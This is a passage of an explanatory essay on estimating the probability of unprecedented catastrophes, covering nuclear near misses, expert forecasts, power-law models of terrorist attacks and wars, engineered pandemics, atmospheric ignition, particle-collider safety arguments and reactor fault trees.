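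Baum and colleagues do not calculate a probability, because it would take too much guesswork. According to the National Academies, a reliable risk analysis should in principle cover every path to the outcome, which is especially hard for something with as little precedent as nuclear war. Researchers can at least add new scenarios to Baum and colleagues' model as people think of them.

A longer list of incidents doesn't by itself improve the estimate, for the same reason that Hellman's first two steps can be merged into one. None of the 59 incidents after 1945 led to nuclear war, so the rule of three puts the chance of war per incident below 3/59, or about 5%. The incidents occurred over 72 years, a rate of 0.82 a year. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of 3/72, or 4.2% a year, the same limit that the 72 years would have given without any incidents. To learn more from near misses, an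 analyst has to judge how close each one came to war.

### How close the near misses came

Gordon Woo's counterfactual analysis is a way to make that judgement. As Beard and colleagues explain it, analysts should sometimes take a near miss, change details that might easily have been different, and ask what would have followed. The expected number of wars in the record is then the sum of the probabilities assigned to the incidents. With Kennedy's lower figure, 1962 counts as a third of a war, or 0.4% a year over 81 years. With Bundy's, it counts as a hundredth of a war, or 0.01% a year. The Jeffreys prior also adds a fraction of a war, but Woo's method at least requires analysts to give reasons for the size of the fraction.

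Those reasons can be weak. During the 1962 crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Hellman suggests that, if the reports are correct, there was about a 25% chance that the crew would have fired, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. Baum and colleagues cite other accounts in which Arkhipov calmed the captain but the submarine never came close to firing.

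Experts also disagree about the wider record. Baum and colleagues cite one study that found many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and another that found none had come close since 1945. The disagreement is partly about what a near miss shows. In 1980 a faulty computer chip set off alerts and American bomber crews prepared for take-off, but nobody launched an attack. The incident shows both that warning systems fail and that people can catch the failure before it does harm.

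Other peaceful outcomes are harder to credit to safeguards. On 27 October 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles, and only the pilots' discipline still controlled their use. Soviet fighters never reached the American planes. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* attributes the crisis's possible escalations to incomplete information, subordinates who acted inappropriately, and mistakes. An incident that ended well by luck should raise the estimated risk much more than one stopped by a planned safeguard, but a simple count gives them equal weight.

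Spencer Graves proposes estimating the risk from two incidents, the 1962 crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, by asking how likely an equivalent event would be to end in war. One critic called this rank speculation. Graves replied that refusing to speculate has the same practical effect as assuming the risk is negligible, which is also speculation. He is right that governments have to act on some assumption, but a range that reflects the uncertainty may be too wide to help them much.

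### Incomplete and secret records

The list of known incidents is also incomplete. The US government did not learn about the nuclear torpedoes until 40 years after the crisis. Baum and colleagues think their list is fullest for the United States, which is relatively open about its past, and less complete for incidents connected with nuclear terrorism. Andrew Bennett argues that the known close calls can help set a lower bound on the risk, since there have presumably been more than public sources reveal. He also says that case studies cannot produce precise estimates.

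New evidence can also make an incident look less alarming. After the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, reports claimed that Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had authorised the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons for use against Egypt and Syria. A witness later said instead that her defence minister had proposed a demonstration explosion at an unoccupied site and that she had refused. A story that a Soviet submarine carried nuclear weapons during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan seems to have come from a misunderstanding of the term "nuclear submarine". The known incidents therefore give a lower bound only if they happened as described.

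### Whether 1962 still applies

Even a perfect account of the 1962 crisis would not settle whether it belongs in the same reference class as a crisis today, that is, whether the two are similar enough for a frequency based on one to apply to the other. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link after the crisis. Locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons also became widespread later, although Hellman expects commanders would unlock the weapons if war seemed close. These changes are reasons to expect a lower risk than in 1962.

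Other changes suggest that the risk has risen. Kennedy kept the missiles secret from the public for almost a week by persuading newspapers to hold the story, and in that time he moved from favouring air strikes to choosing a naval blockade. Hellman doubts that today's media would give a president that much time to think. There are also more pairs of nuclear-armed rivals. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and both already had nuclear weapons during the latest one Hellman lists, in 1999.

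Hellman assumes a constant risk because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come, but he thinks the worst month of 1962 probably carried more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of that time. Hellman (2022) puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war in a crisis like the one in 1962 above 10%. An average can still be useful over many decades, but it is much less useful for any particular year.

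### Recent forecasts

Forecasters can consider changes missing from the historical record. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters in spring 2024 for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked for the probability that by 2045 one or more nuclear incidents "will cause the death of more than 10 million humans" within a five-year period. They also asked a sample of the American public and listed earlier surveys that used different questions.

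| Year | Respondents | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047, beyond a warning shot | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | Same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | US public sample | Same | 10% | 0.5% |

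The 2024 question required a far larger disaster than the 2005 one, so the experts' lower figures don't mean that they have become less worried. The 20% forecast implied an 80% chance of no attack in the ten years after 2005, so the lack of an attack doesn't refute it. Laplace's rule would give about 20% for the period covered by the 2024 question. The experts' estimate was well below that and the superforecasters' was lower still, so both groups were relying on much more than the length of the record.

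Williams and colleagues also asked what would change the forecasts. The median respondent thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. The median expert also thought a secure communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter.

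In late 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 12% chance that a third world war would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, with estimates ranging from 5% to 40%. The forecast includes wars in which no one uses a nuclear weapon.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) uses a method like Hellman's but with more steps. In three workshops in 2024, 36 specialists and skilled forecasters considered imagined crises set in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next: 100 more deaths, an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use and then an attack on a US state. They could also add probabilities for skipping stages.

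The estimates differed enormously. The organisers conclude that forecasting mainly exposed real disagreements about how wars escalate, including which routes are most likely and whether anyone could control events after the first nuclear use. The definition of "use" included a test explosion outside a country's own territory. Participants generally thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way to cross the nuclear threshold, so their forecasts of first use were not forecasts that a city would be destroyed.

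Forecasters with excellent records can also disagree widely. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London in the following month. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest.

Governments still act on such estimates. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that even a rise from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious, and that such concerns were part of the reason the US was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

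## Inferring large attacks and wars from smaller ones

No nuclear war has happened since 1945, but thousands of terrorist attacks have, and the past two centuries saw about a hundred wars between states. Seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate how often very large ones happen, and some researchers use smaller attacks and wars to estimate the frequency of very large ones in the same way.

### The power-law tail

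Researchers usually describe the sizes of attacks and wars with a power law. Among events of at least size x₀, the share that reach size *x* or more is

P(X ≥ x) = (x/x₀)^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. If α is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, and if α is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare. This ratio is the same at every scale, from 10 deaths to 100 or from 1 million to 10 million. Human heights do not follow a power law. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, calculate that if Americans' heights did, with roughly the real average, 180 million people would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

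Small differences in α greatly change estimates for much larger events. With an α of 1.4, the share of attacks killing at least 100 people that would kill at least a million is 10,000^(−1.4), or about 1 in 400,000. With an α of 1.0, it is 1 in 10,000, which is 40 times as high.

To fit the curve, analysts usually choose the α that makes the observed sizes most probable. For *n* events, all of at least size x₀, this is

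α = n / [ln(x₁/x₀) + ln(x₂/x₀) + … + ln(xₙ/x₀)]

with a standard error of about α/√n. The 2007 study found 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, and estimated α at 1.38 with a standard error of 0.06. (Many papers report α + 1 instead, so the same fit can appear as 1.38 or 2.38.) Analysts also have to choose x₀, because small events often don't follow the curve. A starting point that is too low lets those events distort the fit, and one that is too high throws away data.

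It also matters whether α is above or below 1. Events that kill ten times as many people are 10^α times rarer. With an α of 1.4, attacks in each tenfold size range kill about 40% as many people in total as those in the range below. With an α of 0.5, they kill about three times as many, so most of the expected deaths come from the largest possible events.

### Attacks as large as that of 11 September 2001

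The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether an attack of that size was a freak event. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, removed the New York attack and fitted curves to the rest. The largest remaining attack was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

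A power law with an α of about 1.4 fitted the attacks that killed at least ten people. Two other heavy-tailed curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, fitted about as well, but they eventually fall faster than any power law. Clauset and Woodard therefore reported results for all three. To allow for chance in the data, they drew 10,000 random samples from the recorded attacks, refitted the curves to each sample and averaged the results.

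| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law from 10 deaths upward | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law with the starting point re-estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The first power law gives each deadly attack a 0.0027% chance of being that large. Over the whole record this comes to

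1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 = 0.30

None of the curves implies that the attack was extremely unlikely, which is good evidence that it was not. But the curves only had to be extrapolated from 500 deaths to 2,749, and their probability estimates would differ much more for an attack that killed a million people.

The estimate also depends on how an analyst groups the attacks. International attacks made up only 12% of the database but had a heavier tail, with an α of 0.93. Taken alone, they give a 48% chance of at least one attack as large as the one in New York. Fitting the attacks separately by weapon type and combining the results gives 56%.

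Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021. It was 19% to 46%, depending on the curve, if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, 4% to 12% if there were 400, and 64% to 94% if there were 10,000. The yearly number had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan, so a forecaster would have had to predict the course of such conflicts before using the curve.

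Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that participants in a published discussion of the paper questioned how best to model rare events and whether attacks are independent draws from a single distribution. Clauset and Woodard accept that it would be foolish to assume this in a strong sense, for example over very long periods, but argue that the data support the assumption for the whole world over several decades.

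### Wars and the "long peace"

In the 1940s, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars begin at random at a constant average rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates Clauset's 2018 test of this idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The smallest had 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, had 16.6 million. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, α was 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. If the pattern holds, the chance of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

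Many scholars think the risk of large wars fell after 1945, and call the period since then the "long peace". Only five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939. Clauset simulated many histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the post-war one. The post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance.

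The risk may still have fallen. The observed rate of large wars halved, and the test cannot distinguish a real halving from chance. If the halving was real, the 43% would fall to about 25%.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, also found no sign of a decline. They studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied so much that sixty years without one is very weak evidence of a decline. They found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500.

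Cirillo and Taleb's fit gives an α of about 0.67. A power law with an α below 1 has an infinite average, which is impossible for deaths because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population, then 7.2 billion, moved to infinity. A war with 50 million deaths hardly moves on the stretched scale, but one with 3.6 billion moves to about 5 billion. They fitted the curve on that scale and then converted it back. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, with death tolls scaled up to today's population, the fitted average was 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million in the historical record. The difference comes largely from possible wars worse than any on record, so it can't be checked against historical data.

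Other researchers do find a change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) tested for shifts in the distribution of battle deaths without assuming when they happened. It found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the World Wars, and others in the 1830s and 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in the raw sizes of wars but some evidence that an individual's risk of dying in battle has fallen since 1947.

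Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Dividing deaths by world population shows how dangerous war is for an average person. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars are unchanged. Raw death counts are the right measure for estimating the chance of a war that kills some fixed number of people, and the evidence for a decline in them is weaker.

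### From small biological attacks to human extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended power laws much further, to estimate the risk of human extinction from biological weapons. For terrorism they used an α of 0.5, taken from earlier work on chemical and biological attacks. The share of attacks that would kill more than 5 billion people is then

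(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) = 0.000014

The estimate assumes that there is one attack a year and that one in ten attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, for example because society broke down afterwards. This gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

For war, they used an α of 0.41, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, which implies that about 1 in 10,000 wars would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would be responsible for a death toll that large, and again a 10% chance of extinction. The resulting extinction risk is 0.5 in a million a year.

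Millett and Snyder-Beattie called this a "naive" extrapolation and meant it only for rough comparisons of cost-effectiveness. They also cite an informal survey at a 2008 conference, in which the median estimate was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. The annual risk this implies is more than 100 times their estimate for terrorism.

The terrorism estimate rests on very little data. Its α matches the one that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch estimated in 2007 from only 19 chemical and biological attacks. Their figures count the injured as well as the dead, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the exponent to deaths alone. One attack, the Aum Shinrikyo cult's release of sarin nerve gas in Tokyo, accounts for 96% of the casualties, and Clauset, Young and Gleditsch warn that the recorded figure for that attack is too high.

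The standard error of that α is 0.2. Raising α by one standard error, to 0.7, gives an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 60 million, and lowering it by one, to 0.3, gives about 1 in 8,000. These risks differ by a factor of more than 7,000, even though one standard error is a fairly narrow margin. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also extended their curve by a factor of a million, whereas Clauset and Woodard extended theirs to an attack about five times as large as the next one in the data.

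The number of attacks is also uncertain, though it matters less. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, or about 0.7 a year. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* counts 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020, or about 4 a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of one a year includes hoaxes and threats. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. A curve that starts from one death should be multiplied by the rate of deadly attacks, which is about 40 times lower than the rate of all incidents on that list.

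The war estimate may be too low for a similar reason. The formula starts from wars with one death, but standard lists include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. If the 97 wars came from such a list, starting the formula at 1,000 deaths would make the estimate 17 times higher.

### Whether the curve continues

A distribution that fits past events well can still be wrong about larger ones. Death tolls may have an upper limit that is not visible in the data because no event has yet come near it. With an α of 0.5, raising the limit a hundredfold raises the average death toll about tenfold, so the choice of limit can affect the estimate as much as the recorded events do. Cirillo and Taleb report that their conclusions hold for any limit between 6 and 9 billion deaths, but this range excludes much lower limits, and no conflict in their data killed more than 19% of humanity.

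Researchers also choose the shape of the curve. Beard and colleagues cite an estimate for influenza pandemics that assumes an exponential distribution, which makes extreme events far rarer than a power law does.

Gaps in the records can change α. Before 1998, the terrorism database left out most attacks in which the attackers and victims came from the same country, and its α was around 1.0. After the database began to include more of them, α rose to about 1.5. With that increase, the estimated share of attacks killing at least 100 people that would kill at least a million falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Getting every death toll wrong by the same proportion matters less, because it leaves α unchanged.

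The death tolls of wars are disputed. Fagan and colleagues cite the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which killed about 20 million people by common estimates. A standard dataset records about 111,000 battle deaths, and only for the later part of the conflict. Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by randomly removing up to a tenth of the large conflicts and re-estimating α, 100,000 times. The estimate stayed below 1 in more than 99% of cases, so the heavy tail does not depend on a few doubtful entries.

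Extrapolation also assumes that the process that produces small events can produce very large ones. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, looked for such a process in yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They compared each year of a war with the year before and found that deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. A few large increases in a row can turn a small war into a huge one. Simulations with this escalation reproduced the historical range of war sizes, while those without it produced too few large wars.

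This is the best evidence that small and large wars share a cause, but it also shows that the pattern can change as wars get larger. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, which limited their final size. Wars between states showed no such tendency, although the evidence comes from only 18 wars. None of them was nuclear, and a nuclear war could kill more people in a day than most wars do in years.

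The evidence is weaker for terrorism. Clauset (2009) proposed a single process that could produce attacks of all sizes in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, but noted that researchers knew little about what makes some attacks deadlier than others. The 2007 study found an α of about 1.5 for explosives and 0.5 for chemical and biological weapons. If those figures are right, most attacks above some very large size would be chemical or biological, however rare such attacks are overall, and a curve fitted to all attacks together would understate the danger.

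### Why an engineered pandemic is different

A bomb can kill only the people within its reach, but a contagious pathogen spreads by itself. The size of an outbreak depends mainly on how many others each infected person infects. If the average is 0.5, ten initial infections lead to about 20 in total, and if it is 0.9, they lead to about 100. Above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity or precautions stop it. In the simplest model, a large outbreak with an average of 1.5 infects 58% of the population. A modest change in the pathogen can therefore turn a hundred infections into billions, without the attacker needing more people or material. Some malicious software also spreads by itself, which makes cyber losses hard to estimate for similar reasons.

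Past attacks give little information about where a new pathogen would fall on this scale. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 17 people and killed five, but anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. Natural epidemics are a better guide to how far a contagious disease can spread, and Marani and colleagues' curve for them has an α of 0.71. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that evolution often trades deadliness against ease of spread, while an engineer might be able to combine the two.

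An epidemic curve would also not show how often anyone would release such a pathogen, which depends on how many people are both able and willing to do so. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their models are based on historical data and so leave out what they see as the main source of future risk, which is technology that makes advanced biological weapons much easier to build.

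## Calculating the chance of an accident that has never happened

Some accidents have no smaller versions to extrapolate from, such as a nuclear explosion setting the whole atmosphere alight. Analysts can try to calculate from physical laws whether such an accident is possible. If they can't, they can split the accident into steps and look for evidence about each one.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

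In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues on the American atomic bomb project whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more heat and fusing more nitrogen until the reaction spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, quickly worked out that this was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

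Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains how it works. The reaction can spread only if freshly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss comes from hot electrons, which give off X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. Konopinski and his colleagues calculated both rates at a range of temperatures and called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". Ignition would need a safety factor below 1.

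Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that at high enough energies every collision leads to fusion, and that each fusion releases as much energy as the most powerful likely reaction. Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, was lowest near 100 billion degrees, at about 1.6. Yiu (2020) reports in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* that real bombs briefly reach tens of millions of degrees.

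This kind of calculation gives a safe answer even when the true fusion rate is unknown, as long as the assumed rate is too high. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the rate with a purpose-built accelerator and found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. The check was worth making because hydrogen bombs can release about a thousand times as much energy as the first atomic bomb.

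The calculation was weaker on how a reaction would spread. As Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the 1946 report left open a remote chance that burning could spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. It gave no probability of catastrophe.

A probability became famous anyway. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. (Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is about a ninth of what Buck wrote.)

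Bethe believed that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". If the physics in the 1946 report is correct, he was right. That leaves open how likely the physics in such a report is to be wrong.

### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

The same question came up again when physicists built machines that smash particles together at very high energies. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000, its laboratory commissioned a safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The review considered three ways in which a collision might destroy the Earth:

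- It might create a tiny black hole that went on to swallow the planet.
- It might create a "strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical substance called strange matter, which would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.
- It might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state. The change would spread outwards at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

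The main argument for safety is that nature has already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth all the time, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, did the arithmetic for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Each square centimetre of the Earth receives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ sufficiently energetic cosmic rays a second. Multiplying by the Earth's area in square centimetres and its age in seconds gives

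(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) = 3.5 × 10²²

Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. The Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion.

This argument has two gaps. One is that cosmic rays hit matter that is standing still, so whatever they create keeps moving at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. Collider beams meet head-on, so their products can be slow enough to stay. For black holes, Ellis and colleagues address this gap by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving ones. These stars have survived far longer than they could have if cosmic rays had been creating dangerous black holes in them.

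Dar and colleagues estimated the risk from strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, where the products can move slowly. Any strangelets would drift into newly forming stars and blow them up, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often this happens. They concluded that ten years of running RHIC had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth.

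The other gap is survivorship bias. Evidence from the survival of other planets and old stars largely avoids it for black holes and strangelets, but not for vacuum decay, which would reach us at the same moment as any sign of it. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom addressed vacuum decay with their argument from the Earth's late formation, which limits natural catastrophes of this kind to one per billion years. They combined this limit with the RHIC review's claim that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. Dividing the limit by 1,000 gives a maximum risk from accelerators of one in a trillion a year.

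Kent disputed both numbers in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, arguing that a strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so planets that formed late are no more likely to have escaped than planets that formed early. This argument is correct for strangelets and black holes, but vacuum decay would wipe out a region of space whether or not it contained planets yet. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that on the RHIC review's most cautious assumptions, natural collisions would cause disasters only ten times as often as colliders, which raises the limit to one in 10 billion a year.

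Theoretical work also suggests that high-energy collisions are very unlikely to trigger vacuum decay. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that the chance is comparable to that of the vacuum decaying spontaneously. Physicists are less sure about the underlying theory. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 20 specialists, who on average gave a 46% chance that the vacuum can decay at all. Eleven thought that no technology, however advanced, could trigger decay, while five gave at least a 90% chance that some technology could. Stone and colleagues stress that the answers have no bearing on the safety of present or planned colliders.

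### How small is small enough

Dar and colleagues described their limit as safe and wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this does not follow from the limit, because a risk of 2 in a billion a year adds up to a likely catastrophe over 500 million years.

Kent also multiplied the limits by the number of people at risk. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and the RHIC review's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, means 60,000. An earlier version of the review had put the corresponding limit at 1 in 10,000 and said that one of its cautious cases still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed that judgement and said that their theoretical arguments were convincing without the limits from cosmic rays.

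These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero, but the limits alone could not show that the risk was acceptable. Kent argued, based on the standards that regulators apply to radiation, that the risk of destroying the Earth should be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, even if future generations are given no weight. The limits from cosmic rays are all far higher than that.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

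It is doubtful whether any argument could justify a figure as low as 1 in 10¹⁵. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes that the calculation is right. Let *X* be the catastrophe. The argument for safety is either sound or flawed, and the catastrophe could happen in either case, so its total probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

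A safety report supplies only the first of these four quantities. Suppose that it gives a chance of one in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001001

The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Other assumptions give very different results.

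| Chance of a flaw | Chance of catastrophe if flawed | Total, when the report says one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 900 million |

The correction hardly matters when the calculated risk is 10%, but it can be far larger than a very small calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the LHC's laboratory, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a dangerous mistake in the reasoning, the 10⁻⁴⁰ adds almost nothing to the total risk.

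There is some evidence about how often scientific arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. Dar and colleagues' strangelet argument has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

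Nuclear weapons physics provides a more direct example. In March 1954, scientists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had produced the atmospheric ignition report, tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. They understood the general theory, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

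The probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Most mistakes in a safety argument don't mean that the activity is dangerous. RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out survivorship bias in its safety case, and correcting the mistake didn't change the conclusion. One approach is to use the risk a sensible person would have assigned before seeing the argument. For a new collider, that might reasonably be far below 1 in 1,000, because physicists had already run many generations of less powerful machines without harm.

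Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive, the total risk must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They wrote that it would be "overly bold" to assume this without a substantial argument, and called for more work before the collider ran. However, they had no evidence that the chance was above 0.15%, and the formula can't be used to estimate it.

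Critics have said that, by this reasoning, nobody should drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the original estimate of one in a billion is right, the average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times that estimate.

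A second, independent argument makes it less likely that the whole conclusion rests on a mistake. The argument that black holes made by the LHC would be harmless has three layers. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and the charged ones that cosmic rays make would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun and done visible damage by now. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, the survival of dense stars would still rule out the dangerous kinds. If each layer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. The first two layers aren't independent, but their connection makes them less likely to fail together. Black holes evaporate and lose charge through such similar processes that one that didn't evaporate would probably keep its charge. In most engineered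 systems, connections between safeguards make them more likely to fail together.

### Fault trees, event trees and reactors

Engineers can calculate the chance of a disaster that has never happened to a machine by combining the failure rates of its parts, if those parts have failed before. One way is to use an event tree, which traces the possible consequences of a starting event. Suppose a main cooling pipe in a nuclear reactor breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000. The core would melt once in a million years. If the building around the reactor fails to hold the radioactive material in one meltdown out of ten, a large release would happen once in 10 million years.

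Analysts can estimate the chance that the emergency cooling fails by using a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose the cooling fails if both its pumps fail or if it loses power. If each pump fails once in 100 times, independently of the other, both fail once in 10,000. If the power fails 9 times in 10,000, the cooling fails about 10 times in 10,000, or once in 1,000. Analysts multiply probabilities when several things must all go wrong and, if the probabilities are small, add them when any one failure is enough.

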